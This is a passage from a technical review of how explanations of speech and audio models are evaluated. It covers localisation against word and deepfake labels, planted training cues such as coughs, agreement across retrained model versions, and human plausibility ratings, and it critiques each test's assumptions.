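That result gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Suppose a word lasts 0.3 seconds in a six-second recording, and the average score is 0.4 inside the word and 0.2 outside it. The explanation would pass, although about 90% of its total score falls outside the word. A stricter test would measure the share of the total score that falls inside the word.

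They also checked frequencies, using "so" and "no", which differ in one sound. The "s" is a hiss with most of its energy above 4,000 Hz, while the "n" is a murmur around 250 to 300 Hz. Averaged over 143 recordings of "so" and 46 of "no", the SPES scores for "so" were high at frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and those for "no" peaked near 300 Hz. The scores for both words also had peaks near 500 and 1,200 Hz, which fit the vowel they share. For "so", the scores lay at slightly higher frequencies in women's recordings than in men's, as expected from the difference in their voices.

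Fucci and colleagues rightly present both analyses as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, because the analyses show only that the scores match where a phonetician would look.

In a follow-up, *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to many more sounds. They applied SPES to 2,191 TIMIT recordings that their recogniser had transcribed without error, kept the top 3% of cells in each map, and measured how often these cells coincided with the frequencies that characterise each sound. For vowels, these frequencies are the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Listeners distinguish vowels mainly by the first two formants.

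| Feature | Match for men | Match for women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, first formant | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Vowels, second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Vowels, fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh", strongest frequency | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| "f", strongest frequency | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| "v", strongest frequency | 12.9% | 9.1% |

The low figures for "f" and "v" could mean that SPES explains these sounds badly, or that the expected answer is poor, since both sounds spread their energy widely and their strongest frequency is not very distinctive. Fucci and colleagues suggest a third reading, in which the recogniser lacks a clear cue and compensates with others. If the SPES maps are assumed to be faithful, as this reading requires, the mismatch is evidence about the recogniser. Someone testing SPES would have to count the same mismatch against it. The comparison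 can be used to study the recogniser or to test SPES, but not both, and independent evidence, such as a deletion test, is needed to choose between them.

### Finding the fake part of a recording

Deepfake detection seems to suit localisation tests well, because people often cannot hear what is wrong with a fake and so cannot judge an explanation by ear. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* avoids this problem by using PartialSpoof, a dataset of partly fake recordings in which the fake stretches are labelled. If a detector classifies such a recording as fake, a good explanation should presumably give its highest scores to those stretches.

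The study compares four methods on a detector built on wav2vec 2.0. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity of one layer, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are faster approximations of SHAP, and GATR, the study's own method, combines attention with gradients. The measure of which stretches an explanation favours is

RCQ = 100 × (average score in the stretches − average score overall) / average score overall

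If the average score is 0.33 for fake moments and 0.30 for all moments, the RCQ of the fake stretches is 10%. The table also gives the study's result from masking the highest-ranked moments in a related dataset, where each recording is entirely real or entirely fake.

| Method | Errors after masking (higher is better) | Stretches favoured | Share of total score in fake stretches | Share of top-ranked moments in fake stretches |
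|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | fake | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | real | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | fake | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.56 | fake | 0.44 | 0.51 |

GradientSHAP did best in the masking test by a wide margin but was the only method to fail the localisation test. The study resolves the conflict by majority vote across all its measures, which favours GATR. But voting makes sense only if the measures all estimate the same thing. If GradientSHAP found the moments that the detector needed, and these fell outside the labelled ones, then the labels may be the wrong standard.

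The failure may also be smaller than it looks. The study reports an RCQ of −1.000 for GradientSHAP on fake stretches and 1.000 for the other three methods, but it divided each method's values by the largest of them. A method that favoured fake stretches by 1% would therefore get the same 1.000 as one that favoured them by 50%. The shares of total score run only from 0.40 to 0.45, which suggests that none of the methods separated real from fake speech very sharply.

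Two studies give independent reason to doubt the labels. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024) found that detectors trained on partly fake recordings focused more on the joins between real and fake audio than on the fake speech itself. *WeDefense* (2026), a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, repeated the analysis and also found the highest contribution at the joins. A detector that relies on joins can classify these recordings correctly, but a faithful explanation of it would match labels for fake speech poorly. However, both studies used Grad-CAM, which may itself be unfaithful, and their findings may not apply to detectors trained on wholly real and wholly fake recordings, which would have had no joins to learn from.

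Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), the same four researchers who created the partial-spoof test, built a more detailed reference answer in *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*. They paired real recordings with copies that had passed through a vocoder, software that generates a waveform from a compact description of speech. The speaker, words and timing are identical in each pair, so any difference comes from the vocoder. They smoothed both spectrograms, calculated the difference in each cell relative to the real recording, and marked the 5% of cells with the largest relative differences as the correct answer.

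Three established methods scored between 6.5 and 8.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of highlighted cells that are correct with the share of correct cells that are highlighted. Highlighting a random 5% of the cells would score about 5. Grinberg and colleagues then trained two models to predict the marked cells. One, which received the detector's internal features, scored 45.7. The other, which received the spectrogram but nothing from the detector, scored 55.3. On a second dataset, the two scored about the same, at 49.7 and 49.3.

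So the best score on the first dataset went to a program that did not use the detector at all. It is an audio version of the label-matching program, which picks out sensible words in a command without using the model. Grinberg and colleagues compare it to a person searching for artefacts by hand, and they report no faithfulness scores for it because it does not depend on any detector. Such a program could be very useful for showing people where a recording has been altered. But its result shows that an explanation can score highly on localisation without being faithful.

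### Words that do not depend on their own audio

An annotation of speech records where a sound occurs, which is usually a matter of fact. The localisation test adds the premise that the model relied on the sound at that place more than on the rest of the recording. For a recogniser, this means that it identified each word from the stretch of audio in which the speaker said it.

The premise is reasonable but not guaranteed. Neighbouring sounds carry information about each other, because the resonances of a vowel shift as the mouth moves into the next consonant. The recogniser can also use the text it has already produced. Fucci and colleagues found that a question mark often depended on "what" earlier in the sentence, and "years" on the number before it. A question mark has no sound of its own, so no localisation test could score an explanation of it.

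Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how often the premise holds for words. They replaced the audio of one word, supplied the model with the correct text up to that word, and compared the probability of the word before and after the edit. Their measure is the Acoustic Evidence Contribution, or AEC:

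AEC = (1/K) × Σ [log p(token | earlier text, original audio) − log p(token | earlier text, edited audio)]

The sum runs over the word's K tokens. The exponential of the AEC is the factor by which the original audio made the word more likely per token, and Sailor and colleagues call the word's dependence on its own audio strong if this factor is above 2.

For example, suppose a model writes "bedroom" as "bed" and "room". Silencing the word lowers the probability of "bed" from 0.9 to 0.3, a factor of 3. The probability of "room" stays at 0.9, because the model receives "bed" as earlier text and can predict "room" from it. The AEC is (log 3 + log 1) / 2 = 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of 1.73. The word therefore counts as weakly dependent, although "bed" became three times less likely. Averaging over tokens may somewhat overstate how many longer words are weakly dependent.

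Sailor and colleagues tested four specialised recognisers and two general audio language models on audiobooks, meetings and TED talks. They used a forced aligner to find when each word was spoken. The main results come from replacing words with silence, but the effect was about as specific to the intended words when the replacement was noise or music. The table shows the share of single words, among those each model transcribed correctly, that depended only weakly on their own audio. Both columns are averages over the three collections.

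| Model | Weakly dependent words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

Between a third and a half of the correct words fell below the threshold. This share can't be predicted from a model's accuracy. Granite Speech made the fewest errors but had the second-highest share of weakly dependent words. Across all 18 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.03.

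As a check, Sailor and colleagues had the models transcribe the edited recordings without supplying the correct text. They sorted the words that the models had originally transcribed correctly into fifths by AEC. In the lowest fifth, the models still wrote the word 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection, even though its audio was gone. In the highest fifth, they did so about 1% of the time. The AEC therefore predicts behavior in ordinary transcription and isn't just a product of supplying the correct text. However, both measurements use the same edit, so a badly placed word boundary that left part of the word audible would affect both.

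Sailor and colleagues caution that weak dependence does not mean the model guessed the word from context. The neighbouring audio may have contained enough of the sound. Because speech is redundant, the model may also have used the word's audio even if it could manage without it. The AEC measures whether the model needed that audio, not whether it used it.

The share of weakly dependent words is also not the share that a faithful explanation would get wrong in a localisation test, because the test uses ranking, and a word's own audio can rank first even if its effect is small. This may be common, because editing one word rarely affected words further away. About 70% of the edited words crossed the twofold threshold, compared with 1.3% of the unedited words at least two positions away. A weakly dependent word may therefore not depend much on any single stretch of audio, in which case small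 differences would decide the ranking. To find out how often a faithful explanation would fail, researchers would have to mask every word in turn and record which one affected the target most.

Still, the measurements undermine the use of word times as the correct answer. An explanation that assigns little importance to a word's own audio may be accurate, yet it would score poorly on a localisation test. An explanation that always highlights the word's own position would pass every time, even though a forced aligner could produce it without the model. Most listeners would also expect that explanation, so a localisation score partly measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this objection to comparing explanations with human annotations.

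The premise is safer when the task is simply to detect a sound. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from such tasks, including detecting the word "little", detecting dogs, and counting the kicks in a sequence of drum hits. They assumed that only the annotated events contain useful information, and they explained only correct predictions, since a model that gets a recording wrong may have used something else. They scored explanations by AUC, the probability that a moment inside an event is ranked above a moment outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For "little", every method they tried scored close to 1.0.

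The assumption that a model relies on the annotated sounds can fail even in simple tasks. Each drum sequence contained ten hits, so a model could in principle count the other drums and subtract to get the number of kicks. The rankings for this task also depended on the test, with SHAP ranking best on a masking test and worst against the annotations. Bolaños and colleagues trust the annotations over the masking test, and they show that it matters little if the annotations are too long. Most of a drum hit's energy comes at the start, and when they kept only the first quarter of a second of each annotated kick, the best method's score rose to nearly 1.0 while the order of the methods stayed the same. This check does not address the possibility that a model uses sounds outside the annotations.

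### Planting the answer in the training data

Researchers can do better by deciding what the model will rely on. Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random point in every clip labelled "happy" in IEMOCAP, the set of acted conversations, and trained an emotion model on the altered data. Its AUC for recognising happy clips was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a model trained and tested on the original clips. This large gain shows that the model had learned to use the coughs. Their best explanation method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92.

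The position of a cough is a better answer to compare an explanation with than the position of a word, because there is evidence, separate from any explanation, that the model uses the cough. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, obtained more direct evidence of this kind. They trained a model to recognise spoken digits and added pink noise, a soft rushing sound, only to the zeros. The model classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the speaker had said. Bolaños and colleagues could have run a similar check by adding coughs to sad and angry clips.

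The noise experiment also shows why a localisation test in time alone can miss a cue. Vielhaben and colleagues explained the model with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Plotted over time, the explanation looked much like that of a model trained on clean recordings, except that it also marked the silent beginning and end as relevant. Plotted by frequency, the relevance scores clustered below 50 Hz, where the noise was. Because the noise ran through the whole recording, only the frequency plot could locate it.

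In their other test, Vielhaben and colleagues used artificial signals, which left almost no doubt about what a correct explanation should highlight. Each signal was a mixture of pure tones, and a small network had to identify which of four target tones were present. It was right 99.9% of the time, so it must have used the target tones. The share of the positive score that fell on those tones was 0.94 for Integrated Gradients and two similar methods, and 0.51 for plain gradients. But when the explanations were computed over short windows, each a tenth of the signal, the 0.94 fell to 0.36, because short windows cannot separate tones that are close in frequency. So even when the correct answer is known, a low score may be due to the units used to express the explanation rather than the method that produced it.

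Planted cues have their own limits, because they establish only one thing that the model uses. The original emotion model did fairly well without coughs, so the altered one may still have used the speaker's voice. An explanation that ranked a cheerful word above the cough would therefore not necessarily be wrong. Coughs and noise are also easier to find than a change in intonation. Finally, the result applies to a model that researchers trained for the purpose, which may behave differently from the one that people use.

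A cough detector would also pass the cough test without using the emotion model. Explaining two models on the same recording, one trained with the planted coughs and one without, would reveal this, because a cough detector would highlight the cough equally for both. Bolaños and colleagues show this comparison for one clip. The cough scored highest in the explanation for the model trained with coughs. For the other model, the word "great" scored highest and the cough scored low.

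## Whether a method gives the same explanation twice

Researchers cannot plant a cue in a model that is already in use, but they can still repeat an explanation method and check whether the explanation changes. Shen and colleagues did a version of this with speech classifiers, and most of the explanations changed a good deal.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, distinguishes reliability from validity. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe reliability as the consistency of scores when a measurement is repeated. Validity is how well the scores capture what the investigator wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

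An unreliable scale cannot be valid. If it shows 60 kilos and a minute later 75, at least one reading is badly wrong, and someone who sees only one reading cannot tell how much to trust it. Similarly, if a method ranks "up" as the most important word for a prediction, then ranks "heat" first on a second run with the same model and recording, at least one ranking is wrong. Shen and colleagues treat validity as largely the same as faithfulness and argue that researchers should establish reliability first.

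This reasoning assumes that the thing being measured hasn't changed. A person's weight does not change by 15 kilos in a minute, but it may over a year. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, and that the choice depends on how people will use the scores. To repeat an explanation, researchers could rerun the method on the same model, add slight noise to the recording, as LEAF-X's stability score does, or retrain the model. Shen and colleagues retrained the model, so their results are harder to interpret than two readings from a scale.

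### Nine versions of the same model

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each of three tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and classifying the intent of spoken commands from the Fluent Speech Commands dataset. For the first two tasks, they used 12,040 Common Voice recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The nine versions for each task had different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. All nine started from the same pretrained weights, and the layers that turn the waveform into frames stayed frozen.

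The researchers then used Saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Feature Ablation (another name for leave-one-out) to explain every version's predictions on the same test recordings. They applied each method to the waveform, a spectrogram and the learned frames. Since wav2vec 2.0 does not accept spectrograms, they added a step before the model to convert the spectrogram back into a waveform.

Their measure, inter-seed agreement (ISA), is the overlap between the highest-ranked parts of two explanations:

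ISA = (1/N) × Σ |T_i(n) ∩ T_j(n)| / |T_i(n)|

T_i(n) is the set of positions in recording n with the top 20% of scores in version i's explanation, and N is the number of recordings. Nine versions form 36 pairs. In a ten-word sentence, the top 20% is two words, so if one explanation picks "bedroom" and "heat" and the other picks "bedroom" and "up", their agreement is 0.5. Two random rankings would have an agreement of about 0.2, because each position in the first set has a one-in-five chance of being in the second. Shen and colleagues estimated this chance level by shuffling the scores.

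### Low agreement, except for masked words

Agreement between fine-grained explanations was mostly below 0.6. Integrated Gradients usually scored highest but did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks, and LIME was often barely above chance. The one exception was Integrated Gradients applied to the learned frames for gender, which had a median agreement of about 0.7, with wide variation between pairs.

Averaging the scores over each word did not raise agreement above 0.6 for any method on the intent tasks, although Shen and colleagues expected it to help because small differences should cancel out. Masking whole words from the start worked much better. LIME and Feature Ablation then reached what Shen and colleagues consider acceptable agreement on intent, and the type of input made less difference. For gender and speaker, they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input.

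Redundancy may explain why averaging helped the masking methods so little. Silencing 10 milliseconds of "heat" removes almost nothing, because the model still has the rest of the word. In Gatto's results, even silencing whole phonemes of "heat" one at a time made no difference. Averaging thirty scores near zero gives another score near zero, so noise determines which word ranks first. Shen and colleagues likewise suspect that the effects of such small, highly correlated pieces are tiny and noisy.

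This explanation fits Integrated Gradients less well, because that method's scores add up to the full change in the output. Part of the problem here may be the averaging. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores within each word so that long words would not rank higher just for being long, but this can favour short ones. Suppose "bedroom" lasts half a second and its scores total 0.6, while "the" lasts a tenth of a second and its scores total 0.15. Per second, "the" scores 1.5 and "bedroom" only 1.2, so "the" ranks first although it contributed a quarter as much. Adding up each word's scores would have matched masking the word more closely.

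### What counting the top 20% does to the results

In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so two explanations agree fully if they rank the same word first, however much they differ on the other four. In the *increase* scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat", "up" was well ahead, followed by "the" at 0.260 and "Turn" at 0.250. A very small change could swap "the" and "Turn", which would halve the agreement if the test counted two words but has no effect when it counts only one.

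It is much harder for fine-grained explanations to score high on agreement. A three-second recording contains 300 slices of 10 milliseconds, so the top 20% is 60 slices. Suppose that only 30 slices matter and that two explanations both find all of them. Each must still include 30 more from the 270 that don't matter. If noise determines which ones, the explanations will share about three of them, and their agreement will be about 33 out of 60, or 0.55, although they agree on every slice that matters. Some of the scores below 0.6 may therefore understate how well the explanations agree on the important slices.

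The easier target makes word masking look better than fine-grained scoring. It cannot explain why word masking did better than averaging over words, because both methods have to match only one word in a five-word command. It may explain part of the difference between tasks, since a longer sentence from Common Voice requires two or more words to match.

### Why intent differs from gender and speaker

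Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the evidence is spread through the recording. An intent usually depends on a few specific words, so only masking those words changes the output, and the explanations for the nine versions can't differ much. The cues to a speaker's gender or identity run through the whole recording, and different versions may use different parts of it. Even if all nine used the entire recording equally, a correct explanation would give every part almost the same score, and noise would determine which fifth ranked highest.

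An experiment on text supports this account. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned a language model 200 times to sort ten-word sentences into two classes, one always containing the name "John" and the other containing "James" in its place. They explained 100 equally accurate versions with layer-wise relevance propagation and measured how well each explanation correlated with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

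This result may also help explain why, with masked words, agreement in the speech experiment was lower for location than for action and object. Shen and colleagues suggest that the commands may contain redundant cues to the location. But the label *none*, for commands that name no room, is also a class marked by absence, so different versions could easily rank different words first. Separate agreement figures for commands with and without a room would show whether this matters.

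The account predicts low agreement for gender, yet the best fine-grained result was for gender. This may be because each learned frame is a list of numbers, and the top 20% can include the same few entries from every frame. If certain entries carry pitch, two explanations could agree on them without agreeing on any particular moment.

### Do equally accurate models use the same evidence?

Disagreement is a fault of the method only if model versions that start from the same weights and reach the same high accuracy rely on comparable features. Shen and colleagues state this premise explicitly, and it is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg called the model assumption. If the premise is false, and one version recognises a speaker by the voice while another uses the hum of the microphone, a faithful method should explain them differently, and high agreement would count against the method.

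Shen and colleagues support the premise by noting that the versions made nearly identical predictions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means complete agreement, first on all test recordings and then on those that at least one version got wrong.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all recordings | Agreement where at least one version erred |
|---|---|---|---|
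| Gender | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The overall agreement adds little to the accuracy figures, because two models that are each right 99.9% of the time can differ on at most 0.2% of recordings, whatever cues they rely on. The errors are more informative because they show what happens when the usual cues fail. On those recordings the versions often gave different answers, which suggests that they weigh the cues differently, at least in hard cases. This evidence is weak, though, because the last column leaves out every recording that all nine versions got right, which automatically lowers agreement, and for gender it covers at most a few dozen recordings.

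The shared starting weights are a better reason to expect similar explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks and compared the top-ranked features of pairs that made the same prediction. One dataset consists of acoustic measurements of spoken letters. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the data or in dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The difference was smaller for images. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also reports that image models fine-tuned with different seeds were more alike (about 0.89) than models with different pretraining (about 0.80).

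But models that start with the same weights can still end up behaving differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that began with identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training examples. Most seeds of the two best models did well on unfamiliar kinds of images, but one of the five seeds for one model and two of the five for the other did substantially worse. This comparison involves no explanation method, so it is evidence about the models themselves.

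Attributions can also differ widely between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a French language model 200 times to distinguish news from opinion. Among the 100 versions closest in accuracy (95.0% to 95.7%), explanations of the same text correlated at only 0.13 for one short news text and 0.38 for another. For one article, two versions' explanations highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while a third version's highlighted political actors such as "government" and "European Union".

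In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), Thackshanaramana found something similar across 24 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. Of the pairs of models that made the same prediction, 35.4% had attributions with a rank correlation below 0.5. Rates were highest for pairs of different types, such as a decision-tree model and a linear one. Pairs of neural networks, which are closest to Shen and colleagues' case, still had a rate of 34.4%, compared with 6.7% for pairs of linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes the networks' rate to their sensitivity to starting weights and training order. Shen and colleagues' versions shared most of their starting weights, so their rate could well be lower.

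These attribution studies are not conclusive on their own, because an unfaithful method could produce the same disagreements. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. But together with the image models that generalised differently, the studies make the premise too uncertain to judge a method by. The premise is most believable for intent, where the deciding words limit what a model can use, and least believable for gender and speaker, where it matters most to the interpretation.

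### Telling a bad method from a real difference

Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation involve no random draws, so they would give identical scores to two versions of a model that responded identically to every possible input. When the scores differ, the versions must respond differently to some input, although it may be a half-silenced recording that would never occur in use. LIME masks random combinations, so its scores can differ between runs on a single model. Running it twice on each version would show how much of its low agreement comes from this randomness, but Shen and colleagues compared only different versions.

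In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose that explanations should differ when models work differently and match when they work alike. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) An explainer that always highlighted the loudest fifth of a recording would score a perfect 1 for inter-seed agreement, but it would fail this standard because it could never reveal a difference between models.

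How much consistency matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who asks why a particular system rejected a caller's voice needs an explanation of that system, even if another version would have rejected it for different reasons. A researcher who wants to know which sounds identify speakers in general needs results that hold across versions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

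Masking could help to separate the two sources of disagreement. Suppose the explanation of version A ranks "bedroom" first and that of version B ranks "heat" first. Researchers could silence each word in turn and compare the effects on both versions. If silencing "bedroom" weakens A's prediction more and silencing "heat" weakens B's more, the explanations differ because the versions do. If silencing "bedroom" weakens both predictions more, B's explanation is wrong. Feature Ablation already uses silence to compute its scores, so testing it would require a different replacement, such as noise. Researchers could also test the premise without any explanations, by giving all nine intent versions a spoken word that was not in their training data, such as "bathroom". Versions that had learned to match the same sounds should make the same mistake.

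## Asking people whether an explanation is convincing

Plausibility is a matter of human opinion, so the most direct way to measure it is to show people explanations and ask what they think. Pastor and colleagues did this for the scores their method gives to words in spoken commands. People rated the explanations well, but it is less clear what we can conclude from good ratings.

### Thirty-five people rate word scores

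Pastor and colleagues recruited 35 unpaid volunteers from university courses and research laboratories near their institutions. All knew English and Italian to at least an upper-intermediate level, and 32 were under 30. Most had moderate or advanced knowledge of machine learning, but most had no experience with explainable AI.

The instructions defined a plausible explanation as one that agrees with human reasoning and convinces people because it sounds reasonable, clear and "like something a person would consider". Participants were told to consider whether the scores matched their expectations, whether they would have given the same explanation, and whether it seemed believable and made sense for the task.

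Participants saw the scores in a colour-coded table like the one for "Turn up the bedroom heat". As a check, they first chose between LIME's scores and random scores for one recording from Fluent Speech Commands and one from ITALIC, the Italian dataset. All 35 preferred LIME's scores both times. They then rated ten LIME explanations per dataset, each for a different recording, on a scale from 1 (not plausible at all) to 4 (very plausible). The mean rating was 3.13 for English (standard deviation 0.787) and 3.37 for Italian (standard deviation 0.75). Pastor and colleagues conclude that the explanations are highly plausible in both languages.

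Both means are well above 2.5, the middle of the scale. But participants never rated random scores on this scale, so we don't know how low a bad explanation would have scored. A mean can also hide failures, since nine explanations averaging 3.3 and one averaging 1.6 would give 3.13 too. The check may have raised the later ratings, because almost any sensible table looks good after a random one. The English mean may be lower because each English table explained three labels at once, while each Italian table explained only one.

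The study also compared three displays: the table of numbers, a transcript with highlighted words, and a bar chart. The table had the best average rank in both datasets (1.54 for English and 1.80 for Italian, where 1 is best). The highlighted transcript came second for English (1.94), and the bar chart came second for Italian (1.89). Pastor and colleagues suggest that bar charts work well for a single label, while colour makes it easier to compare several. The evidence for this is thin, because participants saw only one recording per dataset in the three displays, and the overall preferences for Italian did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). The clearest result was that highlighting alone made it harder to compare the importance of words. It scored 2.60 out of 4 for ease of comparison in English and 2.74 in Italian, while the other two displays scored between 3.37 and 3.66.

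The ratings cover only part of what Pastor and colleagues' method does. The study left out emotion recognition, where the word scores had done worst on sufficiency, and the scores for pitch, speaking rate, noise and reverberation. Participants rated only LIME explanations, which the researchers chose because LIME had done better on faithfulness, so the study cannot show whether people would find leave-one-out or a gradient method just as convincing.

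The most important omission is a control that is convincing but unfaithful, since random scores are neither. The label-matching program, which doesn't use the model at all, would have been a much tougher comparison. If participants had rated its explanations 3.2 out of 4, we could learn very little about LIME from its score of 3.13.

### Did participants judge the sound or the text?

The table shows a transcribed word above each score, although the score belongs to a stretch of audio. Pastor and colleagues checked that the recordings in the study were intelligible, but participants could have answered every question without listening to them. Anyone who reads "Turn up the bedroom heat" and the label *bedroom* can tell that "bedroom" should score highest.

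The ratings therefore probably measure how well the scores fit the text. This matters because some of the most likely faults in these explanations, such as a misplaced word boundary, can be heard but don't show in the table.

A simple way to test whether sound affects people's ratings would be to give one group the transcripts and tables and another group the recordings, with the highest-scoring segments played separately. If the ratings were the same, the sound contributed little to them. Recordings whose words and tone disagree would make a stronger test, since a cheerful sentence in a miserable voice should give readers and listeners different expectations. *Beyond saliency* (2025) compares explanations of emotion models with experts' accounts of how emotions sound, instead of asking people to rate the explanations.

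### When a method does well on both criteria

Pastor and colleagues describe faithfulness and plausibility as crucial to making explanations meaningful and trustworthy, and they report that their method has both. It is tempting to conclude that the method has been validated. Spelled out for LIME, the argument would be:

1. Masking the words that LIME ranks highest lowers the model's confidence much more than masking random words.
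2. Explanations can pass this test only if they report what the model relied on.
3. People rate LIME's explanations as convincing.
4. If a method's explanations report what the model relied on and people find them convincing, people can rely on them to understand the model's predictions.
5. People can therefore rely on LIME's explanations.

Steps 1 and 3 are measurements that hold for the commands the researchers tested. Step 2 is false, as the label-matching program shows. The program would probably pass both tests on these commands, so passing both does not show that a method provides any information about the model.

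Step 4 applies averages to individual explanations. The faithfulness scores are averages over 3,793 English and 1,441 Italian recordings, while the ratings cover ten of each. If 80% of a method's explanations are faithful and 80% are convincing, up to 20% could be convincing but unfaithful, and a reader could not tell which ones.

The two results also support each other less than they seem to, because when a model works sensibly, an explanation that picks the obvious word scores well on both tests. The results differ when the model relies on something odd, such as the hum of a fan in the recordings of angry speakers. A method that reports the hum will then score lower for plausibility than one that highlights an angry word. Choosing methods by their combined score could therefore favour those that hide a model's faults.

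Researchers could test whether people prefer accurate explanations by planting a cue in the training data, as Bolaños and colleagues did with coughs. They would show people two explanations of the resulting model, one based on the cough and one on a happy word, without saying which was accurate. If people found the happy word more convincing, their ratings would favor the wrong explanation.

### Rating written explanations of deepfakes

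Written explanations are easier for most people to follow than scores or heatmaps. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, generated them for recordings from PartialSpoof, a dataset of partly fake speech. One model turned attribution heatmaps from deepfake detectors into descriptions of suspicious times and frequencies. An audio language model, Qwen3-Omni, then wrote the explanation from these descriptions and the recording. In the fullest versions, it also received the three acoustic features that SHAP ranked as most important to a separate small classifier.

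Twenty annotators rated a random sample of 600 explanations. Each annotator heard five clips and read six explanations of each, written from different evidence. They rated correctness, support from audible evidence, specificity, and how much the explanation missed, all from 1 to 5. They also chose the best of the six for each clip, making 100 choices in total. The last two columns of the table come from a separate comparison with the dataset's labels. Overlap is the time shared by the predicted and labelled fake stretches, divided by the total time the two cover. Inside accuracy is the share of explanations whose predicted stretch lies entirely within the labelled one.

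| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support | Specificity | Missing (lower is better) | Chosen as best | Overlap | Inside accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 3.15 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 7 | 0.269 | 0.049 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 14 | 0.224 | 0.482 |
| Saliency | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.15 | 15 | 0.239 | 0.489 |
| LIME | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 2.30 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.811 |
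| All methods, one detector | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 21 | 0.242 | 0.492 |
| All methods, three detectors | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 30 | 0.134 | 0.295 |

The annotators rightly gave the lowest ratings to explanations written from the audio alone, which rarely placed the fault inside the fake stretch. But among the other five versions, their favourite was the worst at locating the fault. This version, which used evidence from three detectors, won 30 of the 100 choices but had the lowest overlap of all six and the second-lowest inside accuracy. They also rated it by far the most specific, and precise details may persuade people even when the details are wrong.

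LIME shows the reverse pattern, with the best inside accuracy but the lowest correctness rating of the versions that used attributions. Li and colleagues also raised the volume of each highlighted region by 1% and measured how much the detector's output changed per unit of area. LIME's regions had 327 times the effect of the audio-only ones, compared with 22 times for the next best version. But LIME's regions were very narrow, which makes them more likely to fit inside the labelled stretch and also favours them when the effect is divided by area, so these figures do not show that LIME is the most faithful.

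The annotators also knew that every clip was fake, so they didn't have to decide whether an explanation justified the verdict. They may also have been unable to check many of the explanations' claims by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners, who correctly identified 71.2% of fake recordings and 64.1% of real ones. Since people mistake about a third of real recordings for fakes, they can probably hear something suspicious in any part of a clip that an explanation identifies as suspicious.

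Showing the annotators explanations written for a different clip would have revealed how much they depended on suggestion. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) uses such a control for a system that answers questions about audio from written notes. Three audio language models rate how well the notes fit the clip, and also rate notes from another clip. The researchers then alter the notes to test separately whether the answers depend on them. This second test is also important for deepfakes, because a text can describe a fake recording accurately without describing what the detector used. Li and colleagues had told the writing model to give priority to the audio and treat the attributions only as supporting evidence.

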